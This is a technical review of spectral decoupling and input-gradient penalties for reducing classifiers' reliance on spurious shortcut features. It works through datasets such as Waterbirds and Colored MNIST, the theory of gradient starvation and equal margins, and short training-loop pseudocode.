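# Spectral decoupling, input-gradient penalties and input dropout as defences against spurious correlations

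## Shortcut features and the datasets built to expose them

A spurious correlation is a link between a pattern in the input and the correct label that holds in the training data but fails in later use. Classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, pick up such links easily. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Many remedies require labels for the misleading pattern or data gathered under several distinct conditions. Spectral decoupling, input-gradient penalties and input dropout require neither. Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores, an input-gradient penalty penalises outputs that react strongly to small changes in the input, and input dropout deletes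 random parts of each input during training. All three are small changes to ordinary training, and their results vary a good deal with the data. Researchers therefore test them on datasets where they have set or counted how often the misleading pattern occurs with the label.

### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become the usual example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water,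 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

The bird is the core feature, the input pattern that the model is meant to use and that stays predictive when the setting changes. The background is the shortcut feature, or spurious feature, which correlates with the label in training but not later. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The distinction therefore depends on how people will use the classifier and cannot be read from the pixels alone.

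Write the label y as +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. From an image x the classifier computes a single number f(x), the logit, and turns it into a probability of "waterbird" by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The margin is m = y·f(x), positive when the prediction is right and large when it is confidently right. (Some authors use "margin" for the distance between a data point and the decision boundary, a related but different quantity.) The cross-entropy loss on one image is

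log(1 + e^(−m)),

which comes to 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never reaches zero. Plain training minimises the average of this loss over the training set and adds no penalty; the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

The input gradient is the list of derivatives of the logit f(x) with respect to each pixel value. If its entries are large over the lake and close to zero over the bird, a slight change to the water affects the logit much more than a slight change to the bird. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) therefore treat input gradients as an indication of which features a model uses. This indication is local, because a derivative describes only small changes.

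Average accuracy can almost completely hide a classifier's reliance on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, was 60.0%. The two can differ this much because the average weights each combination by its share of the training set, so rare combinations barely affect it. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of about 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

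### Why plain training takes the easier feature

Cross-entropy depends only on the margin, so a margin of 5 lowers the loss by the same amount whether it comes from the colour of a lake or the shape of a bill. Which feature supplies the margin therefore depends largely on which one gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the network's weights, learns fastest. That feature keeps its early advantage because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin shrinks as the margin grows. The slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and under 0.01 at a margin of 5. Images that the network already classifies confidently from the background therefore contribute little to further learning about birds, an effect known as gradient starvation.

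*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition of "easier". It measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature. If the feature is a single number, and positive examples all lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the line, the boundary needs four. Both features can predict the label perfectly, and a network with enough capacity could use both.

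Shah and colleagues measured how much networks relied on a feature by replacing its values with those from randomly drawn examples, which destroys its link to the label, and checking how the predictions changed. On synthetic data with one linear feature and many five-band features, all perfectly predictive, scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling every five-band feature at once changed nothing. This held even with 249 banded features and one linear one. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the linear feature was removed. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. After a constant number of training steps, its weights on a linear input exceed those on a three-band input by a factor of roughly the square root of the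 number of inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, which falls to exactly zero once the margin is large enough, rather than cross-entropy.

A rival account ranks features by strength or scale instead of by the shape of the decision boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. It found that a small image network favoured the colour of a large object over that of a small one, even where the small object's colour predicted the label better. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which introduced spectral decoupling, measures a feature's strength by a singular value of a matrix built from the network's derivatives and the labels. In Hermann and colleagues' view, this measure mixes reliability with availability.

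The readings agree about Waterbirds, where the background is both plain in texture and large in area, but they may differ on other datasets. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the spurious features in real datasets are simple by their definition.

### Setting the agreement rates

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that much of this work uses partly artificial images because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature, whereas in a composed image the experimenter decides what the features are. The experimenter chooses two patterns that can vary independently, designates one as the core feature and the other as the shortcut, and fixes how often each agrees with the label in the training set. The experimenter then makes a correlation-breaking test set, in which the shortcut is random or reversed and only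 the core feature predicts the label. When researchers cannot compose the images, they count how often attributes occur together in existing ones, such as hair colour and gender in the celebrity photographs of the CelebA dataset.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces one such dataset to two bits of input, a digit class and a colour, described by how often each disagrees with the label. Those two rates, in training and at test time, capture most of what matters about a dataset here. A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 50% on a test set where the shortcut is random and far less on one where it is reversed, so accuracies on the two kinds of test set are not comparable.

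When features are fully redundant, the shortcut and the core feature each predict the label correctly on every training example. Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, by stacking a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks.

| MNIST-CIFAR | Agrees with label in training | Agrees with label at test, digit randomised |
|---|---|---|
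| Vehicle (core) | 100% | 100% |
| Digit (shortcut) | 100% | 50% |

Four standard image networks all used the digit alone. Randomising the photograph had no effect on their outputs, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Treating the vehicle as the "core" feature is a choice made for the test, and the digit could equally have been chosen.

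An imperfect shortcut leaves some exceptions. The core feature always agrees with the label, the shortcut only mostly. Waterbirds is the standard case.

| Waterbirds | Agrees with label in training | Agrees with label at test |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (core) | 100% | 100% |
| Background (shortcut) | 95% | 50% |

Here a classifier that used the bird would fit the training data better than one that used the background, but plain training may still fail to produce it. Shah and colleagues combined a noisy linear feature of 95% accuracy with seven-band features of 100% accuracy, and their networks scored about 95% on new data, relying on the linear feature alone. They scored between 98% and 100% on the training set, so they had fitted most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong without learning the features that explain them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions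 of NTK*, attribute part of the preference for shortcuts to cluster size. They analyse a linear network that fits clustered data with a squared-error loss, and show that the weight on a cluster's direction grows with the cluster's share of the data, provided the examples inside clusters vary. They also show that the preference can persist under a penalty that holds margins down, which is a particular concern for spectral decoupling.

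A dominant shortcut agrees with the training label more often than the core feature does. The best-known example is Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes flipping a quarter of the labels at random, then choosing each colour so that it disagrees with the resulting label with probability 0.2 in one half of the training data, 0.1 in the other half and 0.9 in the test data.

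| Colored MNIST | Agrees with label in training | Agrees with label at test |
|---|---|---|
| Digit (core) | 75% | 75% |
| Colour (shortcut) | 85% (80% and 90% in the two halves) | 10% |

Any model that maximises accuracy on the pooled training data will fail at test, whether or not it is a neural network. When digit and colour indicate different labels, colour is correct about 65% of the time in those data, so the most accurate classifier always follows colour. It scores 85% in training and 10% at test.

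Versions of the same dataset can belong to different cases. Lim and colleagues use a Colored MNIST without label noise, in which the digit always agrees with the label and colour agrees 95% of the time, so colour is an imperfect shortcut. Deleting 240 images from Waterbirds makes its shortcut fully redundant.

### What a penalty cannot find out

Suppose one laboratory wants to classify birds and another wants to classify backgrounds, but both collect only images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Their training sets could be identical, including the labels. A training procedure, whatever penalty it includes, would then have no basis for giving the two laboratories different classifiers. Any classifier would label a landbird on water correctly for one laboratory and incorrectly for the other.

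Teney and colleagues make the same point with bird shapes and blue skies, and conclude that regularisers and network architectures cannot by themselves secure the wanted behaviour outside the training distribution. A penalty can change which feature a network uses by default, for example from the simpler one to the more complex one. That helps if the shortcut is the simpler feature, but the knowledge that it is comes from the person who chose the penalty. Shape is not always the right feature to use either. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that it would be sensible to rely on colour or texture for traffic signs or some medical images.

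They measure the problem by considering all the models that a given architecture can express. The degree of underspecification is the share of these models that belong to the largest subset whose members all have low loss on the training and validation data but disagree with one another on almost every input from outside that distribution. More examples of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity, and neither does choosing settings on held-back data. If the held-back data has the same correlations, a classifier that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds get the same high score, so the score cannot show which penalty strength produced which classifier.

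Roder and Schweighofer in effect tested this limit by training on Waterbirds twice, once with the full training set and once without the 240 exceptions. Removing the exceptions cut the worst-group accuracy of plain training from 74.9% to 33.4%. They stopped training early, based on validation accuracy, which may be why their first figure is higher than the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. A method that retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. The methods that held up had another source of information. One that received the outline of every bird fell only from 85.7% to 79.1%. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, which learned to find birds from 287 images with hand-marked patches, scored 13.1 points higher than the outline method when both trained without the exceptions. Plain training's 33.4% is still well above the zero that a classifier using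 only the background would score. The networks therefore relied heavily on the background but not entirely, unlike in MNIST-CIFAR, where reliance on the shortcut was total, perhaps because these networks started from weights already trained on other photographs.

When a shortcut is imperfect, the training data contain evidence for the core feature in the examples where the shortcut fails. Plain training makes poor use of this evidence, so a penalty could help. When a shortcut is dominant, the pooled data favour the wrong feature, and any method that moves the classifier from colour to the digit must accept a training accuracy of 75% instead of 85%. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the two halves of the training data separate. Colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two halves, while the digit agrees at the same rate, which identifies the digit as the stable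 feature. Shuffling the halves together removes this information, and a penalty on logits or input gradients would not use it even if the halves were kept separate.

### Using every feature or ignoring one

Papers in this field pursue two different aims, often described in the same terms. Some try to make a classifier use all the predictive features. *Gradient Starvation* aims for balanced learning across features, and Shah and colleagues describe the ideal boundary as one that uses every feature, because an attacker would then have to alter many of them to change the prediction. Sagawa, Arjovsky, Roder and their colleagues instead try to stop the classifier from relying on the shortcut.

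A toy classifier shows the difference between ignoring the background and balancing it with the bird. Let c be +1 or −1 according to the bird, let s be +1 or −1 according to the background, and let the logit be a·c + b·s. With a = 1 and b = 0, the background has no influence. With a = 2 and b = 1, the classifier uses both features and still classifies every image correctly, with a margin of 3 when bird and background agree and 1 when they conflict. Worst-group accuracy is 100% in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. With a = b = 1, the classifier uses both features equally, but the logit on a conflicting image is zero, so both classes get equal probability. A method designed to balance feature use may therefore raise worst-group accuracy without making the classifier ignore either feature, and balance alone does not guarantee that accuracy is high.

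Balance is also not always desirable. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that neglecting weaker features can protect against overfitting when training and test data share the same dominant feature. But when the features are fully redundant, trying to use all of them has one advantage over trying to ignore the shortcut, because it doesn't require knowing which feature is the shortcut.

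## How spectral decoupling works

Spectral decoupling adds one term to the cross-entropy loss, the squared logit multiplied by λ/2, where λ is the penalty strength. *Gradient Starvation* derived it from a theory of how features interfere with one another during training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, later gave a different explanation for its success, that it pushes all training examples towards the same margin.

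### Gradient starvation in numbers

Each example contributes to an update of the network's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss at its margin m, α = 1/(1 + e^m). This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, so an example at margin 5 counts about 1/75 as much as one at margin 0.

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has so far learned only the background. It gives a margin of 5 to every image whose background matches the bird and −5 to every other image. At the start, when all margins were near zero, the factors of the 4,555 matching images added up to about 2,280. Now they add up to about 30, while those of the 240 exceptions add up to about 238. Further learning therefore comes mostly from the exceptions. Without them, hardly any gradient would remain, even though the network had learned nothing about the birds themselves.

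The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which argues that a network that learns mainly from frequent features misses informative but rare ones. That analysis assumed one data point per class. *Gradient Starvation* sets up the problem for any number of examples, but its main theorem covers only two features.

### How a strong feature suppresses a weak one

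The theory starts by approximating each logit as a linear function of θ, the change in the weights during training. This approximation is exact in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where training moves each weight very little. Each row of a matrix A contains the derivatives of one training example's logit with respect to all the weights, multiplied by that example's label. The vector of training margins, measured from their starting values, is then m = Aθ.

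A singular value decomposition then factors A into U S Vᵀ. Each column of V is a direction in weight space, which the theory calls a feature. The diagonal matrix S holds the features' strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, which measure how much the margins change when the weights move in each direction. The entry U_ij measures how much feature j is present in example i. The network's response to feature j is z_j = Σᵢ U_ij mᵢ, the sum of the margins, each weighted by the feature's presence in that example.

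Now train with weight decay, a standard penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weights. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives θ = (1/λ)Aᵀα, where α is the list of gradient factors, one per example. Substituting this into m = Aθ gives

m = (1/λ) U S² Uᵀ α.

*Gradient Starvation* derives the same equation from a dual problem in which the α values are the unknowns. Since α = 1/(1 + e^m), each margin m equals log((1−α)/α). The equation therefore couples the α values, meaning that the α of one example depends on the α of others, unless U S² Uᵀ is diagonal.

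The response to feature j at the end of training is

z_j = (s_j²/λ) Σᵢ U_ij αᵢ.

If feature 1 becomes stronger, the margins of the examples that contain it rise and their α values fall. The response to feature 2 depends on the same α values, so it can fall even if feature 2 itself is unchanged. The paper defines this as gradient starvation: the response to one feature decreases as the squared strength of another increases.

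Its Theorem 2 proves that starvation occurs with two features when the first is stronger and U is close to the identity matrix, with small off-diagonal entries δ and −δ. Each example then has mostly one feature and a little of the other. The proof simplifies the equation for small α and keeps only terms of first order in δ. It compares trained networks rather than following one network through training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites the theorem to explain why networks learn from a few low-frequency components of an image, but remarks that the original paper does not explicitly show gradients diminishing over the iterations.

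### Replacing weight decay with a penalty on logits

Spectral decoupling removes the weight-decay term and minimises

Σᵢ [ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) f(xᵢ)² ].

In the linearised network, the sum of squared logits equals ‖S Vᵀ θ‖². The penalty therefore weighs each direction by its squared strength, whereas weight decay treats all directions alike. Repeating the derivation puts a factor S⁻² beside S², and the two cancel:

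m = (1/λ) U S² S⁻² Uᵀ α = α/λ.

Each example now has its own equation, log((1−α)/α) = α/λ, in which no other example appears. As α goes from 0 to 1, the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is one solution, and it is the same for every example. In terms of the margin,

λm = 1/(1 + e^m).

For λ = 0.1 the solution is m ≈ 1.63, so the network assigns about 84% probability to the correct class on every training example. The margin is 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 0.40 for λ = 1.

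A shorter argument gives the same result. Because the label is +1 or −1, the squared logit equals the squared margin, so the loss on one example depends only on its margin. This loss is lowest at a single margin, so a network that can give each training example any margin minimises the total loss by giving them all that one.

The response to a feature is now z_j = m Σᵢ U_ij, which no longer contains s_j. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with two training examples and two features. The matrix U has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the weaker feature has strength 2, and the stronger feature's strength varies from 2 to 6. Solving the equations with λ = 1 for weight decay and λ = 0.1 for spectral decoupling gives the following responses.

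| Strength of feature 1 | Weight decay: z₁ | Weight decay: z₂ | Spectral decoupling: z₁ | Spectral decoupling: z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.21 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.16 | 2.29 | 0.33 |

Under weight decay, the ratio of the two responses rises from 7:1, its value for equal strengths, to about 23:1. Under spectral decoupling, it stays at 7:1. Cancelling the strengths in this way amounts to whitening, or rescaling the features to equal variance. The responses are still unequal because feature 2 counts in favour of the correct label in one example and against it in the other.

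The paper also gives an informal reason to expect this. The network can reduce the loss on an example by relying more heavily on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the logits of every other example that has it, which increases the penalty.

The derivation assumes two classes and the wide-network limit, in which the features stay fixed during training. An appendix extends the argument to several classes. Features do change in ordinary networks, so the evidence for those networks is experimental.

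### The code, and a variant with target logits

In code the penalty takes one extra line:

```
for images, labels in batches:            # labels are +1 or -1
    logits = network(images)
    loss = mean(log(1 + exp(-labels * logits)))
    loss = loss + (lam / 2) * mean(logits ** 2)
    update_weights(loss)
```

*Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2021) gives similar pseudocode and switches weight decay off whenever the penalty is used, as the theory suggests. Puli and colleagues use weight decay and the penalty together.

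The same λ can give penalties of different sizes in different implementations. Puli and colleagues leave out the factor 1/2, which doubles the penalty, so their λ = 0.1 gives a common margin of 1.18 instead of 1.63. The scale also changes if the network has two output scores, one per class, because the logit here is the difference between them. If the scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, the mean of their squares is a quarter of the squared logit.

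A second variant replaces the penalty with (λ/2)(f(x) − γ)², where γ is a target logit. Each class has its own λ and γ, so a two-class problem has four settings. For a positive example, the margin m satisfies λ(m − γ) = 1/(1 + e^m). With λ = 0.1, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the margin from 1.63 to about 2.10. For a negative example, the margin is minus the logit, and the target margin is −γ.

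*Gradient Starvation* introduced the variant with separate settings for each class, for a dataset with far more examples of one class than of the other. According to Puli and colleagues, holding all margins to the same level on imbalanced data may lead the network to fit the frequent class first and overfit the rest, and in the worst case to predict the frequent class for everything. Separate settings encourage equal margins only within each class, but they make the method harder to tune. Pohjonen and colleagues tested both versions on tissue images with small squares cut out. The plain penalty brought no improvement. The four-setting version did, but small changes to its settings significantly reduced the accuracy.

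### Two moons

The first experiment in *Gradient Starvation* uses points in a plane, arranged in two crescents, one per class. In one version, no straight line separates the classes. In the other, a slight shift opens a gap of 0.1 between them, so a straight line can separate them. The network has one hidden layer of 500 units.

Plain training without the gap produces a curved boundary that follows the crescents and uses both coordinates. With the gap, the network separates the classes using only the horizontal coordinate. The gap makes the problem easier, but it leads to a boundary that fits the shape of the data less well and runs very close to some of the points. Because the loss is nearly zero, almost no gradient is left to bend the boundary.

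Several standard remedies failed to restore the curve: weight decay, dropout (switching off random units of the network during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network for each batch of examples), the Adam optimiser and longer training. Changing the architecture or the coordinate system also failed. Spectral decoupling restored the curve and left more room between the boundary and the points.

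The failure of weight decay fits the theory, since weight decay is the penalty that produces the coupling. The evidence consists of plots of decision boundaries, averaged over ten runs, on data with only two input variables.

### Equal margins and the imperfect shortcut

Puli and colleagues reproduced the failure of plain training on an imperfect shortcut with a linear model, which could have driven the cross-entropy to zero with the core feature alone. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of 300 numbers:

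x = (10·z, y, noise).

The second entry is the core feature. The first is the shortcut z, also +1 or −1, multiplied by 10 so that gradient descent learns it faster. The shortcut matches the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The other 298 entries are random draws from a normal distribution. The training and test sets each contain 1,000 examples.

With plain training, the model classified all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser was not stuck. The model had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise entries.

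Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of cross-entropy. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent converges towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin. The shortcut has ten times the scale, so a weight of 0.1 on it is enough for 90% of the examples, and the squared weight is 0.01 instead of 1.

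The model must then correct the exceptions, which it can do using each one's own noise pattern. With k exceptions and d inputs, the squared weights needed for this add up to roughly 4k/d, ignoring chance overlaps between the patterns. With ten exceptions and 300 inputs, the total is 0.13, far less than 1. With about 100 exceptions, as in the experiment, it is 1.33, so the argument is clearest when exceptions are rare. The corresponding theorem requires exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the data, and the number of inputs and the shortcut's scale to be large enough, but it does not require more inputs than examples.

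Weight decay works poorly here because it favours features that need little weight, such as the shortcut. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small amount of weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger amounts gave worse results than none. A penalty on logits does not favour the shortcut in this way, because it depends on the margin a feature produces, not on the weight needed to produce it.

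In this setting, a classifier with equal margins on all examples cannot use the shortcut. The logit is again a·c + b·s, where c stands for the bird and s for the background. The margin is a + b where the two match and a − b where they conflict, so the margins are equal only if b = 0. Puli and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their data. If there are fewer input features than training examples, then with probability 1, any linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin has zero weight on the shortcut and on every noise entry.

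Spectral decoupling leads to this classifier. The loss is lowest when every example has the same margin. The core feature alone can achieve that, so for any λ above zero the exact solution on these data uses only that feature, even though *Gradient Starvation* presents the method as a way to balance features.

Puli and colleagues group spectral decoupling with three other losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough:

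- The σ-damp loss computes cross-entropy on m·(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of m, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and T is a setting. This product rises with the margin, peaks at about 1.28T and then falls.
- The σ-stitch loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u. Beyond it, the loss uses 2u − m in place of m, so that it rises again.
- The marg-log loss adds λ·log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly than the squared logit.

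Spectral decoupling, σ-stitch and marg-log all reached 100% test accuracy on the linear problem within 5,000 passes, and σ-damp came close. With a small neural network, 100 inputs and 3,000 training examples, all four methods reached 100%, while plain training was still below 50% after 40,000 passes. On real data, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 60.1% to 69.9% on a task of detecting toxic online comments, averaged over two runs, with settings chosen on validation data that had group labels.

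Puli and colleagues also argue that gradient starvation cannot explain spectral decoupling's success on their linear problem. Theorem 2 needs U to be close to the identity, which makes any two examples nearly orthogonal. But in their data, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 plus a noise term. They are right that the theorem does not apply here. The cancellation of S does not require near-orthogonality, but it does require a model that can fit any choice of margins for the training examples, and a linear model with 300 inputs cannot do this for 1,000 examples. Equal margins explain the result without either condition, because the model can achieve them using the perfect core feature.

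### Where equal margins are not enough

When the shortcut and the core feature are fully redundant, they agree on every training example and share one singular direction. The logit a·c + b·s then always has margin a + b, so the penalty is the same for every split between a and b with the same total. If the shortcut has ten times the scale of the core feature and the weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps the two weights in the ratio 10 to 1, and the shortcut supplies 100/101 of the logit. Spectral decoupling then limits the classifier's confidence but doesn't change how much it relies on each feature. The classifier would get every example wrong if the shortcut were reversed at test time.

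Exceptions in the training data do not guarantee that a large network will learn to recognise birds instead of relying on the background. It could reach a margin of 1.63 on the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds by memorising them, and on the other images by using the background. Its training loss would then be as low as if it had learned to recognise birds. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a model with more weights than examples has many solutions with equal margins, so something other than the margins must determine which one it learns. They used weight decay for this, and their evidence that combining it with the loss works is experimental.

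Noise in the core feature may also prevent a model of limited flexibility from equalising the margins. Lim and colleagues analyse this for a linear network on clustered data and show that, as λ grows, the decision boundary under spectral decoupling converges to the one under squared-error training. This happens because a large λ keeps each margin m small, and for small margins cross-entropy is nearly log 2 − m/2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)m² gives a parabola with its minimum at m = 1/(2λ), which is a squared-error loss with that target.

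Squared-error training can itself favour a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut works in two clusters that each hold 47.5% of the data and fails in two that each hold 2.5%, and the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and equally far from the origin. If the spread within clusters is a tenth of the centres' distance from the origin, the formula from Lim and colleagues gives scores of 0.98 at the centres of the large clusters and 0.71 at the centres of the small ones, against a target of 1. If the spread is three tenths of that distance, the scores are 0.84 and 0.22. The two scores are equal only when there is no spread.

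This result goes against a conjecture in *Gradient Starvation* that squared-error training is robust, as other researchers had reported, because it avoids gradient starvation. Lim and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on four clusters in a plane. Adding the penalty to cross-entropy moved the decision boundary, which matched that of squared error at λ = 1, so a stronger penalty would have changed little.

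## How L2 and L1 penalties on input gradients work

Where spectral decoupling holds down the logit itself, an input-gradient penalty holds down its slope. Write g for the input gradient at a training image x, with one entry gᵢ per pixel. The two penalties, which training adds to the cross-entropy on each image, are

L2: λ Σᵢ gᵢ²  and  L1: λ Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

The L2 and L1 penalties treat every pixel alike. In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w for every image, so the L2 gradient penalty is ordinary weight decay and the L1 penalty is the lasso, the standard way of pushing some weights to exactly zero. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, and the penalty limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in each training image without directly constraining any particular weight.

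### Which gradient, and where

Many versions differentiate something other than the logit. With two classes, the gradients of the loss, of the predicted probability and of the logit all lie along the same line. They differ by a factor that depends on the margin:

| Quantity differentiated | Margin 0 | Margin 2 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
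| Predicted probability | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| Sum of both classes' log-probabilities | 0 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

A penalty on the loss gradient, the oldest form of the method, almost disappears on images that the network classifies confidently. A network can lower this penalty by raising its margins instead of becoming less sensitive to its input. In contrast, the gradient of the sum of log-probabilities is zero at the decision boundary and nearly full size on confident images. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) used this sum in a penalty restricted to marked pixels and found it slightly more stable than the log-probability of the top predicted class, though the two were comparable.

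With more than two classes, each logit has its own input gradient. These gradients form the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class, and Jacobian regularisation penalises the sum of its squared entries. Penalising only the top logit's gradient takes less compute, but predictions depend on differences between logits, so the network can avoid the penalty by responding to the input through the other logits instead.

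The penalties can also apply to inputs other than pixels. Some experiments pass images through a frozen network, whose weights were fixed after earlier training, and train only a linear layer on its output features. The gradient with respect to those features is the layer's weight vector, so the L2 and L1 penalties are again weight decay and the lasso, and their effect depends on the scale of the features.

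An L2 penalty squares each entry of the input gradient, so it pushes the entry toward zero with a strength proportional to the entry's size. An L1 penalty uses absolute values and pushes with the same strength however small the entry gets. This is why L1 can produce exact zeros and L2 usually doesn't.

### A second backward pass

Ordinary training runs backwards through the network once per step to find how the loss depends on the weights. A gradient penalty needs an extra pass, because the input gradient must exist before the program can ask how it depends on the weights:

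```
for images, labels in batches:            # labels are +1 or -1
    logits = network(images)
    loss = mean(log(1 + exp(-labels * logits)))
    g = gradient(sum(logits), images)     # first pass, kept differentiable
    loss = loss + lam * mean(sum_over_pixels(g ** 2))   # for L1: abs(g)
    update_weights(loss)                  # second pass
```

Summing the logits before differentiating is a shortcut that works unless a layer mixes the images in a batch, as batch normalisation does.

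Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this procedure in 1992 as "double backpropagation". They penalised the gradient of the loss to improve accuracy on new data of the same kind. According to Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), they derived the formulas only for a network with one hidden layer; automatic differentiation now handles any architecture. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) penalised the whole Jacobian instead. Ross returned to the 1992 form, with cross-entropy instead of squared error, as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. The unmasked penalties were thus developed for generalisation and robustness to small perturbations, and were later used against shortcuts.

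For C classes the full Jacobian penalty multiplies the cost of double backpropagation by C, as Etmann notes, although a reordering of the calculation saves up to a third of the time in networks with piecewise linear units. Several approximations are cheaper:

- *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) takes a random combination of the logits and penalises its gradient. One gradient then replaces C of them, and over many steps the result averages out to the full penalty, up to a constant.
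- *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) finds the direction of the input gradient, holds it fixed, and measures how much the loss changes over a short step that way. This takes two ordinary backward passes and no differentiation of a derivative.
- *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* also offers a version that penalises each layer's Jacobian separately, with that layer's input held fixed.

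*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) gives an exact formula for the derivative in fully connected networks, which makes random combinations unnecessary there.

A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, is piecewise linear. Its input gradient therefore jumps at the borders between linear regions, and so does the penalty. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch of images keeps these jumps from disturbing training much.

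### What the L2 penalty limits

Change an image x by a small amount δ. To first order,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ.

Of all input changes of Euclidean length ε, the one along the gradient moves the logit most, by ε‖g‖. The L2 penalty therefore limits the worst effect of a small change of given length, but only near the training images, because training computes the gradient only at those points. Ross saw the effect of this limitation on a two-dimensional problem with a very large λ, where networks learned to set the gradient to zero in some regions, usually near the edge of the data.

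Random noise leads to nearly the same penalty. If δ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² at each pixel, g·δ has mean zero and variance σ²‖g‖². Expanding the cross-entropy to second order, and ignoring the curvature of f, gives an average loss of

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (σ²/2)·α(1 − α)·‖g‖²,

where α = 1/(1 + e^m) as before. Training on noisy images thus resembles an L2 gradient penalty whose strength fades with confidence, from a factor of 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. With squared error and a linear model the match is exact, and the added term is σ²‖w‖².

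### Why amplitude decides

Suppose each image is the sum of two patterns on separate pixels, x = c·u + s·v. As before, the signs c and s stand for the core feature and the shortcut; u and v are fixed patterns. The core feature contributes a = g·u to the logit's response and the shortcut contributes b = g·v. The smallest squared gradient that achieves these contributions is

a²/‖u‖² + b²/‖v‖².

One unit of margin from a pattern of length 1 costs 1. From a pattern of length 0.1 it costs 100.

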